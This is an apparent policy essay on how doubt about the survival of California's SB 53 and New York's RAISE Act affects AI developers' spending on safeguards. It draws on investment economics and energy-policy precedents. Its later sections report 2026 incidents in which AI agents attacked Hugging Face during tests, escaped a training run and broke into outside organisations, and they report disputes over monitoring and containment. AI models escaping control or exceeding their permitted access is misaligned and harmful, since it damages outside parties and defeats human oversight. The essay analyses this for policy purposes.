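From January, a bill setting a federal minimum could probably pass the House on Democratic votes alone. In the Senate, 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. That looks achievable, because several Republicans opposed the 2025 moratorium to protect their own states' laws, and a federal minimum would leave stricter state laws in place.

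The President is the larger obstacle. Trump has asked for preemption since 2025 because he wants fewer rules, and a federal minimum would add federal duties while leaving California and New York free to go further. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Democrats are 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. A federal ceiling with weak duties would suit Trump better, but Democratic leaders would have no reason to bring it to a vote. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that displacing state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise, and the election has strengthened that argument.

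The most plausible compromise resembles the July bill, with strong federal duties and a ceiling on a few subjects. Democrats might accept it if the state laws stayed in force until the federal duties began, and Trump might sign it as the single national standard he has demanded. Another incident like July's would make a deal more likely. Without one, Congress will most likely pass nothing in 2027 that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If it does, developers would most likely exchange their state duties for federal ones at least as demanding, possibly after a period when neither applies.

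## How doubt about a law's survival changes spending on safeguards

A developer deciding whether to build an expensive safeguard has to guess what will happen to the state laws. The safeguard will help it comply for many years if SB 53 and the RAISE Act last or a similar federal law replaces them, but if the legal duty disappears, so does part of the reason to build. Economists have studied such decisions for decades, mostly for factories and power plants. Their models are useful here because doubt reduces some kinds of spending a great deal and others hardly at all.

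### What a duty is worth if it might end

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to protect its model weights with a new security system, which has a one-time cost of $10 million. As long as the law requires the developer to follow the framework, having the system saves it $3 million at the end of each year in penalties and other legal exposure. The developer discounts future money at 10% a year, so $1.1 million next year is worth $1 million today. These figures are fictional. Real systems may cost far more, and the laws' own fines are low enough that much of the $3 million would have to come from avoiding lawsuits and lost business.

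If the duty were certain to last forever, the savings would be worth 3 / 0.10, or $30 million, which is three times the cost. Now suppose that after each year there is a chance, h, that the duty ends for good. The company receives the first year's saving for certain, the next with probability 1 − h, the one after that with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Adding up the discounted amounts gives a simple formula:

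value = 3 / (0.10 + h)

The risk of losing the duty therefore works like an increase in the discount rate. If the yearly chance of losing it is 30% (h = 0.3), the savings are worth only $7.5 million and the company should not build the safeguard. At h = 0.2, building it breaks even. A safeguard with a thinner margin is much more sensitive to this risk. If the yearly saving were $1.5 million, a 5% yearly chance of losing the duty would eliminate the gain.

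But it makes no difference to the company whether its duty comes from California or federal law. Suppose the state duty has a 30% chance of ending each year, and in 80% of those cases a comparable federal duty with the same risk of ending replaces it. The chance that the company is left with no duty is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6% a year, and the savings are worth $18.75 million.

| Yearly chance that the duty ends | Share of cases with a comparable replacement | Yearly chance of removal without replacement | Value of the savings |
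|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 | $30 million |
| 10% | None | 10% | $15 million |
| 30% | None | 30% | $7.5 million |
| 30% | Half | 15% | $12 million |
| 30% | 80% | 6% | $18.75 million |

A developer that thinks SB 53 will probably not survive may still have good reason to build safeguards. Its decision should depend less on how many people are attacking the law than on what would follow if they won. The 2025 moratorium would have put nothing in the law's place, while the FRONTIER Act would eventually impose duties at least as demanding on the largest developers. A compelled-speech ruling is more like the moratorium, because a federal disclosure duty would face the same First Amendment objection. With these figures, a 5% yearly chance of such a ruling would weaken the case for building safeguards nearly as much as a 30% chance of federal preemption that usually kept the duty.

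### When it pays to wait

The formula gives the value of building today, but a company can also build next year. Economists call spending irreversible if the company cannot recover it after changing its mind. The usual rule is to invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used a small example to show why this rule fails for irreversible spending.

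A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building today has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $386 in today's money. The owner should wait, because the $800 can't be recovered if the price falls. Pindyck points out that an owner who had to build today or never should still build. He later set out the theory at length with Avinash Dixit in *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck 1994).

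The same reasoning applies to the developer. Suppose a court ruling or a federal statute will settle within a year whether the duty survives. With probability p it survives and lasts forever; otherwise it ends with no replacement. If the company builds now, it pays $10 million, saves $3 million in the first year, and has a chance p of further savings worth $30 million at that point. Its expected profit, in millions of today's dollars, is −10 + (3 + 30p) / 1.1. If it waits, it gives up the first year's saving but spends the $10 million only if the duty survives, for an expected profit of 20p / 1.1.

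| Chance that the duty survives | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$1.8 million | $3.6 million | Wait |
| 50% | $6.4 million | $9.1 million | Wait |
| 80% | $14.5 million | $14.5 million | Either |
| 90% | $17.3 million | $16.4 million | Build |

Building the safeguard now would be profitable if p, the chance that the state duty survives, is above about 27%, but waiting is better until p reaches 80%. Between those two figures, the company delays a safeguard it would build if it had to decide today. If p is 50%, but a federal duty would replace the state one in 80% of the cases where it fell, the chance that some comparable duty survives is 90%. That is above the 80% threshold, so the company should build now.

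*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980, published as an article in 1983) derives such a threshold from the rule that a firm should commit only if delay costs more than the expected regret from committing. In the example, a year's delay costs the company $3 million in savings but earns it $1 million in interest on the unspent money, a net cost of $2 million. If the company builds and the duty ends, it regrets the whole $10 million. The expected regret therefore equals the net cost of delay when the chance of regret is 20%.

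The size of the gain if the law survives does not affect this comparison. Maoz, another economist, notes that Bernanke called this the "Bad News Principle". If legislators doubled the company's exposure from the second year onwards, the system would be worth far more, but the threshold would stay at 80%, because a company that waits can still get the larger savings later. Doubling it in the first year alone would lower the threshold to 50%. An attorney general who wants developers to invest while the law is in doubt would therefore do better to enforce it now than to ask for higher fines later.

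Waiting is also worthwhile only if it brings useful information. Bernanke noted that uncertainty "which is not likely to be shortly reduced" does not affect the decision to invest. Such uncertainty lowers a safeguard's value but gives a company no reason to delay building it. Suppose the developer faces a 15% chance each year that the duty will end, with no ruling or vote that would settle the matter. Building now has an expected profit of $2 million, compared with $1.5 million for waiting a year, so the developer should build now, even though the duty has less than a 45% chance of surviving five years.

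US climate policy has long been subject to this sort of doubt. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the economists James Stock, Diego Känzig and their colleagues used news articles to identify 146 episodes of major policy shifts since the mid-1980s. A company that waited for the policy to settle before making any investment would never have invested.

Some of the doubt about the state AI laws comes from a pending Ninth Circuit decision, which has a rough date, and some comes from the White House's hostility to state regulation, which has no expected end. Waiting for a decision is justified only if it will settle something about the duty in question. A developer would learn little from a narrow ruling in xAI's training-data case about whether it will have to follow a safety framework in 2030, so the pending ruling would be a poor reason to delay a weight-security system.

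A freeze with a known end date can instead make it more profitable to delay building the system. If Congress suspended the duty for three years and it was then certain to return, building the system at once would have an expected profit of $12.5 million, compared with $15 million for building it when the freeze ended. Even a one-year gap between the state and federal duties, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would make it slightly better to wait. The gap would barely reduce the system's value, but the public would get the protection a year late.

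The direction of these effects is much clearer than their size in practice. McDonald and Siegel found in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that, under reasonable assumptions, it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Pindyck thought stability could matter more for investment than tax incentives, but admitted that economists had little evidence of how much uncertainty reduced investment.

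### Safeguards that respond to doubt and safeguards that don't

The example assumes that the whole cost is irreversible and that the law is the only reason to build. Few safeguards are like that.

Much of the cost of a classifier is the computing power it uses to screen each conversation. A company can pay that cost while the duty lasts and stop when it ends, so it gains little by waiting. The same is true of limits on who may use a dangerous capability, where the main cost is lost sales. Money spent on work such as collecting examples to train the classifier can't be recovered, but it is usually a smaller part of the total. If the company in the example could recover half of its $10 million after the duty ended, the threshold for building now would fall from 80% to 60%.

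Spending on weight security is harder to reverse. Protecting weights from a capable thief may require new hardware, redesigned data centres and years of work on access controls. Spending on audit capacity is also hard to reverse, because developers have to build records and internal controls that an outsider can check, and audit firms have to train people for a market that might vanish. The audit firms may be more vulnerable than the developers, because developers have other uses for good records, while a firm set up to serve the Illinois law has few other customers if that law does not survive.

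Doubt about a law matters less when a company has other reasons to build a safeguard. Suppose that $1 million of the $3 million yearly saving comes from customers' demands and general liability law, and would continue without SB 53. That alone is worth $10 million over time, so the company should build now whatever it thinks of the law's chances, because it loses nothing even if the state duty ends. The same is true of much weight security, since the weights are among a developer's most valuable property and it does not want a rival to have them. Doubt about the law is more likely to affect extra protection that commercial self-interest would not justify, such as defences against a foreign intelligence service.

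A long construction time also favours starting early. If the system takes two years to build, a company that waits a year for news has no protection for three years. Delay then costs more than in the example, provided the duty applies for all three years.

Expecting stricter rules can lead a company to spend sooner, but only in some circumstances. The company can usually wait until the stricter law passes, unless it could not finish the work in time or building twice would cost more than building once. Suppose a system that satisfies today's framework costs $10 million and upgrading it next year would cost another $8 million, while a system that meets the stricter standard costs $13 million now. The company should choose the $13 million system if it puts the chance of the stricter law above about 41%. The FRONTIER Act could therefore encourage a large developer to spend on safeguards even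 while it threatens SB 53.

The model also overstates how firmly the state laws bind a developer. Whatever happens in court or Congress, a company can lawfully withdraw a promise from its framework, and it may accept some embarrassment to avoid spending $10 million to keep it. The model applies best to promises that would be awkward to abandon in public.

### Coal plants waiting for a court

Power companies have faced a decision much like the one in the example. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule. From 2010, coal plants in much of the eastern United States would have to surrender two permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, at the edge of the area, asked a court to exclude them. Plants there did not know until December 2008 whether the rule would apply to them.

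Plant owners could cut emissions by installing a scrubber, a large fixed investment that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, or by buying coal with less sulphur, usually on one-year contracts. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared plants in the three states with plants in other states covered by the rule. Among generating units without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have installed one by 2009. Emissions from plants in the three states fell only slightly more than emissions from plants that had never expected the rule to apply. Plants in the three states also seem to have relied more on low-sulphur coal, but the evidence for this is weaker and loses statistical significance when Dorsey controls for fixed differences between plants.

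The court kept Texas and Florida in the programme and released Minnesota. Plants in Texas and Florida were more likely than others under the rule to add scrubbers in 2010, which was about as long after the decision as a scrubber takes to build. Dorsey estimates that delay cost the plants in those two states $333 million in extra permits. Minnesota's plants saved $81 million by not building equipment they turned out not to need, which leaves a net cost of $252 million. Waiting may still have been sensible for each company, since none knew how the court would rule.

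This is the best evidence available for the model, because companies under the same rule faced different amounts of doubt about its survival. Dorsey also found the same pattern among only the companies that ran plants in both groups of states, which makes differences between managers a less likely explanation. But the sample is small, since only 54 units in the three states could have added a scrubber. Other lawsuits threatened the whole rule at the same time, so even the comparison plants faced some doubt.

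Some Texas power plants sold electricity at market prices, while regulators could let others charge customers for new equipment. Doubt about a law's survival held back emission cuts about three times as much at the plants that sold at market prices. AI developers resemble the market-price plants because no regulator guarantees them a return on a safeguard.

The comparison with coal plants also fails in other ways. A power company can install a scrubber in Ohio and wait in Texas, but a developer has one set of weights, and three states now have laws that give it a reason to protect them. Power companies also had to pay for every ton their plants emitted while they waited. Whether a developer is penalized for waiting depends on whether an attorney general notices a broken promise, and at least two of the state laws set no required level of safety. Weak enforcement would make waiting more attractive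 to developers than it was to power companies, but having such laws in several states would make it less attractive.

In 2012 the EPA completed a rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, which survived a challenge by several states. In *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022) inferred how likely plant owners thought enforcement was from when they closed plants or installed equipment. They used plants under states' own mercury rules, whose enforcement was much more certain, as a comparison. A 2023 draft by Gowrisankaran and colleagues put the perceived chance of federal enforcement at 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and 99.9% in 2015.

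The state mercury rules were more likely to survive than a federal regulation, partly because legislatures had passed some of them and agencies had usually negotiated the others with the power companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have a similar advantage, since legislatures enacted both after making concessions to the industry. But the state mercury rules never faced a White House campaign against state regulation in general.

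Gowrisankaran and colleagues also found that removing doubt would not necessarily have helped the public. Settling the question early would have raised the industry's profits by $1.39 billion, but also raised pollution costs by $0.652 billion to $1.776 billion. Many old plants were close to shutting, and doubt encouraged some to close. If closures had been unlikely, early certainty would have reduced pollution.

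The same effect can appear when a developer has to decide today. In the example, building is profitable at a 50% chance that the duty survives, so the developer builds. If it had known the outcome beforehand, it would have built only if the duty survived, which is half the time. Supporters of SB 53 should therefore want confidence that the law will survive, not just a quick ruling, because a ruling against it would remove most of the incentive to build.

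### Wind power and a credit that kept lapsing

Since 1992 the federal production tax credit has paid wind farms for each unit of electricity they generate in their first ten years. Congress wrote it with an end date and often renewed it late. The credit lapsed in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and was due to lapse again at the end of 2012. Wind companies installed about 13 gigawatts that year, then about 1 gigawatt in 2013.

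Congress renewed the credit in the first days of January 2013. But wind farms take a long time to plan and finance, and developers were no longer starting projects they could not finish before the deadline. So an incentive can survive and still lose about a year of investment because companies expected it to end. Developers had also rushed to complete projects in 2012 that they would otherwise have finished later, so the fall in 2013 exaggerates the loss, and a fair measure has to combine both years.

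The 2025 tax and spending bill from which the Senate removed the AI moratorium also cut tax credits for wind and solar power. In April, before the House passed the bill, companies cancelled $4.5 billion in electric-vehicle, battery and wind projects, according to a count by the business group E2 that EcoWatch reported. E2 blamed uncertainty about the credits, but the group campaigns for clean energy, and a count of cancelled projects can't separate the effect of that uncertainty from the effects of tariffs or weak demand.

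Once the bill set deadlines for starting construction, the incentive reversed for projects that could meet them. The head of NextEra Energy, the largest wind and solar company, told investors that its position would be an advantage as companies hurried to start in time, according to Electrical Contractor's *From Boom to Bust*. Legal Planet's *Renewable Energy Policy After the Federal Retreat* (2026) judged that, a year later, the changes had killed promising projects but had not stopped the industry. The Bloomberg Government commentary *Renewable Energy Tax Credit Policy Should Reflect Sector Reality* expected the cuts to affect the next generation of projects more than those already being built.

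The rush to build before a deadline is the effect least likely to carry over to AI. A wind farm that qualifies in time keeps the credit for ten years, even if Congress abolishes it for everyone else. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty*, a theoretical study of guaranteed electricity prices, similarly found that investors are willing to build sooner when a cut in the guaranteed price is more likely, presumably to secure the old terms. SB 53 gives developers no similar reason to hurry, because a developer that builds a safeguard early gets no benefit from the state law after it ends. A threat to the law therefore gives the developer a reason to wait.

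The amount at stake also matters much less to frontier AI companies. The tax credit could decide whether a wind farm made money at all, whereas doubt about a frontier safety law is unlikely to stop a company from training a model. At most, it can change how well the company protects the model.

### Renewable mandates in states that had changed their minds

Many states require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. These mandates are a closer match for SB 53 because they place a duty on companies. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether the mandates worked less well where companies had reason to distrust the state's commitment.

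Fabrizio measured distrust by a state's record on a different policy, electricity restructuring. According to slides for a 2011 presentation of the work, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio 2011), 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries between 1996 and 2001, and eight later repealed them. She then compared yearly investment in new renewable plants before and after each state adopted a renewable mandate, using data from 1990 to 2010.

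In states that had not repealed a restructuring law, average yearly investment rose by 176 megawatts after the mandate, from 28 to 204. In states that had repealed one, it rose by only 63 megawatts, from 45 to 108. The gap remained after controlling for electricity prices, state politics and other differences, and the mandate had no statistically significant effect on investment in the states with a repeal. Companies seem to have reasoned that a state that had abandoned one energy policy might abandon another.

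Fabrizio also separated investment that served a state's own mandate from investment that could serve mandates elsewhere in the region. A history of repeal weakened only the investment response to the state's own mandate. This fits the argument that similar laws in other states can sustain spending on AI safeguards when one state's law might not survive.

The study covered only 49 states, few of which had repealed anything, and Fabrizio listed this as a limitation. States that reverse one policy may also differ from others in ways that affect investment. She looked for such differences and found none that explained the result, but with so few states she could have missed some.

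For AI, the closest parallel is Colorado, which replaced its AI law shortly before the developer duties were due to start. A company might reasonably give less weight to Colorado's next deadline. California and New York have not repealed their frontier laws, and the main threats to those laws are the federal government and the courts. Fabrizio's measure reflects how far companies trust a state to keep its own policy, so her results are weak evidence of how companies respond when outsiders attack a policy the state wants to keep. Her results are also harder to apply to safeguards because a wind farm depends on local demand in a way that a safeguard does not.

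A comparison of Texas and Ontario is consistent with Fabrizio's study. Texas adopted a renewable mandate in 1999, and Ontario announced a target in 2003. By 2010, Texas had far exceeded its 2015 target, while Ontario had built barely half of what it had planned for 2010. Holburn (2012) argues that higher regulatory risk in Ontario was one cause of the difference, but accepts that economic, social and environmental factors may also have contributed. A comparison of only two places cannot show how much of the gap was due to risk.

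The nearest parallel to a moratorium is Ohio's two-year freeze on its renewable and energy-efficiency mandates, which began in 2014. Researchers at the Center for American Progress then interviewed business leaders in Ohio's renewable energy industry, and all of them reported harm, including cancelled projects, stalled hiring and companies turning their attention to other states (Public News Service, 2015). Companies that lose from a policy will usually complain when an advocacy group interviews them, so the interviews show how a freeze can do damage but don't provide a reliable estimate of how much. AI developers can't escape a freeze by turning to other states, and they wouldn't suffer from it in the same way, because they would keep selling the same model everywhere.

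Doubt may also reduce research into better safeguards, because a company can't recover the money if nobody needs the result. *The impact of policy and uncertainty on innovation in the wind industry* found that European countries with a stronger commitment to wind power produced more innovation in it, but that the effect was smaller where policy was uncertain. The comparison is loose because makers of wind turbines do research to sell turbines, whereas developers don't sell most misuse safeguards as products.

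### Carmakers and California's waiver

The dispute over California's car standards is the most direct precedent for a federal attack on a state's rules. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can set them if the EPA grants a waiver, and other states may copy its rules. In September 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the waiver for California's greenhouse-gas and electric-car rules. The Biden administration restored it in March 2022. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking later waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

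Carmakers split over the first attack. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut their new cars' emissions by about 3.7% a year nationwide, while the federal rule completed in 2020 required only about 1.5%. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the federal government in court. General Motors withdrew its support within weeks of Biden's election in November 2020, and the other two did so a few months later.

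The model can explain both sides. Carmakers design vehicles years before selling them, so a company that expected the next administration to restore strict rules (a high chance of replacement, in the terms of the earlier example) had good reason to keep preparing. General Motors changed its position when the election raised that chance. But a position in a lawsuit costs little and is easy to reverse, so it is weak evidence about investment. Companies may also have wanted good relations with California or a better image with customers, and no comparison group shows what they would have spent without the dispute.

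Estimates for electric cars don't isolate the effect of doubt either. The Center for Global Sustainability (2025) projected that a full reversal of federal clean-energy policies would reduce the electric share of new car sales in 2035 from 66% to 42%. That forecast comes from a model in which the policies actually end, and it combines the effects of tax credits, emission standards and other measures.

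Carmakers also had to meet strict standards in Europe and China, so much of their work on electric cars would have been worthwhile whatever happened to California's waiver. Frontier developers are in a partly similar position because the European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that has to do this for Europe loses less by preparing for SB 53 if that law is later preempted.

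Emission standards differ most from SB 53 in what they demand. A carmaker that misses an emission standard can measure the shortfall, and regulators can stop it from selling the car, so it knows what it must spend to comply and can judge whether to delay. Under SB 53, a developer chooses most of its own safeguards and must then do what it said it would. Doubt about the law's survival might lead it to make vaguer promises long before it cancelled any project, and its accounts would not show the change.

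## What developers did on safeguards while the laws were contested

Developers seem to have responded much more to competition and to incidents than to the legal threats against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If doubt about the laws had weakened safeguards, developers should have dropped or postponed some of them while the laws looked most fragile, roughly between Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 and the election in November 2026. The public record for those months contains one clear retreat, when Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause development, and several new precautions, nearly all of which followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

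| Date | Legal events | Safeguard decisions | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365; Hochul signs the RAISE Act | Anthropic publishes a framework for SB 53 | Compliance with SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect; the Justice Department creates its task force | Anthropic describes a much cheaper misuse classifier | Lower cost and fewer mistaken refusals |
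| February 2026 | The White House opposes Utah's bill | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that a watchdog thinks it had promised | OpenAI thinks its framework did not require them |
| February 2026 | As above | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition and the political climate |
| June and July 2026 | House members propose a three-year freeze, then the FRONTIER Act; Illinois enacts its law | OpenAI begins to tighten its test environments | The attack on Hugging Face |
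| August 2026 | California legislators hold a hearing on the attack | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | The summer's incidents |
| September 2026 | California investigates OpenAI; six companies sign the White House accord | OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, then pauses most work on its strongest models | Risk of cyberattacks; another escape |
| November 2026 | Democrats win Congress; California sues OpenAI; Trahan outlines a federal minimum | None apparent | n/a |

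The lack of a pattern in the table is only weak evidence that legal doubt did no harm. The decisions it lists are mostly easy to reverse, so doubt should hardly affect them. Doubt is most likely to reduce spending that is slow, irreversible and private. No developer publishes what it spends on safeguards, let alone how much of that it spends because of a state law, so one of them could have postponed a weight-security project in March without anyone outside the company noticing.

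### Anthropic's framework and its abandoned pledge

Anthropic prepared for SB 53 despite the executive order. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it handles the catastrophic risks that the law covers. This document is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first issued voluntarily in 2023. OpenAI first issued its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, the same year. Of the decisions in the table, only publishing a framework clearly followed the law's timetable, but it probably took little extra work, since these companies had already written much of what they needed.

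The Responsible Scaling Policy had committed Anthropic to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Federal opposition to state AI laws probably does not explain why Anthropic rewrote its central safety policy, despite the timing. Twelve days before the change, the White House had told Utah's Senate leader that it opposed a bill much like SB 53, and the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws was due within weeks. But a company is unlikely to rewrite such a policy in twelve days. SB 53 has also never required anybody to pause, so Anthropic would have faced the same rivals under the same rules even if the law had been perfectly secure.

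Politics does seem to have played a part in another way. Anthropic said it made the change partly because a developer that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals, and partly because the political climate had turned against regulation. A company loses much less by pausing if its competitors have to pause too, and by February 2026 Anthropic had little reason to expect a federal law that would make them. This is some evidence that the absence of stronger rules weakens safeguards, but not that doubt about SB 53 does.

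SB 53 could not have prevented the change even if the pledge had been in Anthropic's compliance framework, because the company is free to amend that framework. The effect on misuse safeguards is also fairly indirect, since Anthropic changed what it would do if its safeguards fell short. There is no sign that it switched off a classifier at the same time.

Anthropic may not have been the only developer to retreat from its safety commitments. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly rates nine leading AI companies, warned in mid-2026 that many frontier developers were quietly walking back theirs. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so it has more reason to notice retreats than improvements.

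### The pauses after the July attack

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards because it thought the test environment was isolated. In August it promised more isolated environments, restricted internet access, tighter controls over model weights and more monitoring, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was "investing significantly more" to intervene faster when models misbehave, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

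OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on some training of models meant for release. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations, explained in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

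Most of these measures keep a company's own agents under control and do little to stop customers from misusing a model. The clearest misuse safeguard came in September, when OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk and limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. SB 53 may have helped a little, because it penalises a developer for ignoring its own framework, but OpenAI had used such risk levels for years before California required anything.

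The new controls did not always work. On 20 September another agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI then paused most other work that let its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

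These pauses came while Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would have ended most of SB 53's duties from the day of enactment. If legal doubt had been the main influence on developers' decisions, they would likely have been cutting back on safeguards. But such a public attack would probably hide any smaller effect of legal doubt, so the summer's events show only that other pressures can be much stronger than doubt about a state law.

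### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

Developers have little reason to spend money on safeguards if nobody enforces the law, however long it lasts. California began preparing for enforcement early. In late 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). But legislators had already dropped independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Without audits, Bonta's office depends heavily on whistleblowers and outside critics.

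The best-known allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk. The group argued that this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

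In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cyber risk and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also accepted that its framework was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

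Nobody has settled who was right. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the complaint seems to have followed. The dispute shows how a developer can benefit from loose drafting. OpenAI clarified the promise in a report released with the model. If that is enough, a company can narrow a commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

Even less is public about how developers have met the incident-reporting duty. Their reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to GovBuddy's copy of the bill. ZwillGen notes that the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027 and will be anonymous and aggregated. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many incidents, if any, developers reported in 2026.

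The Hugging Face attack, the year's most famous incident, fell outside the reporting duty. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Eleven days later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major developer to seek changes to the law. The request was fairly narrow, since it concerned models that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Still, a company that expected SB 53 to disappear soon would have had little reason to ask for improvements.

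### California turns to its general law

Bonta opened an investigation into the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. He sued on 16 November. His office accused the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

News coverage reports claims of unfair competition and public nuisance but does not mention one under SB 53. If those are the only claims, California's most serious action against a frontier developer rests on laws that would probably still apply if SB 53 were preempted.

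California alleges that OpenAI disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents publicly but told investigators about more than 80. It also complains that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major developer has found (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). No court has tested the allegations.

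California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. The state is also seeking two remedies that matter more: an order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and any profits from the practices the state calls risky. An order to install monitoring would impose a particular safeguard, whereas SB 53 does not.

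### Fines, revenue and the cost of a classifier

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which equals about eight minutes of revenue at that rate. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, or about 24 minutes of revenue.

Classifiers cost far more than that. Anthropic's first published version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run a model by 23.7%. In January 2026, its researchers described a version that added about 1%. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers were close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

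Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year running models for customers. If classifiers add 1% to 5% to that, they would cost $50 million to $250 million a year. Counting only the fines, switching them off would save the developer money unless California's attorney general proved 50 to 250 violations a year, each at the maximum fine. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day could reach $365 million a year, more than the classifiers would cost.

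The falling cost of classifiers probably helps safety more than any fine in the state laws. A company has much less to gain if it stops screening conversations when the screening takes up 1% of its computing bill rather than 24%.

### Reasons that would outlast the state laws

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest legal reason for developers to keep safeguards if SB 53 disappears. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies with the most capable models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $40 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

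But European law protects Americans unevenly. A developer that secures a model's weights to comply with it secures them for everyone, but could in principle run a strict classifier for European users and a weaker one elsewhere. The Commission also has almost no record of using its enforcement powers, and it may hesitate to punish American companies while the White House objects to regulation.

Lawsuits are another reason, and the pressure comes from both parties. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats in Congress also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A developer would have to answer those questions even if no state frontier law existed.

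The effect of commercial pressure is harder to judge. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy from a developer with poor security, but a large customer may also demand that the model block fewer requests. Insurers could make safeguards a condition of cover, as they do with fire precautions. Some have instead moved to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. That leaves the developer to bear the loss, but no insurer then inspects its safeguards.

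Investors have a lot to lose from a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, so California has a financial reason to go easy on the companies it regulates. Bonta's suit suggests that the state has not done so so far.

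### Careful developers and careless ones

One reading of this record is that the state laws add little. The leading developers wrote frameworks before they had to, and in the summer they took precautions that neither law required. When California wanted to punish one of them, it apparently used older law. On this view, removing SB 53 would change some paperwork but very few safeguards.

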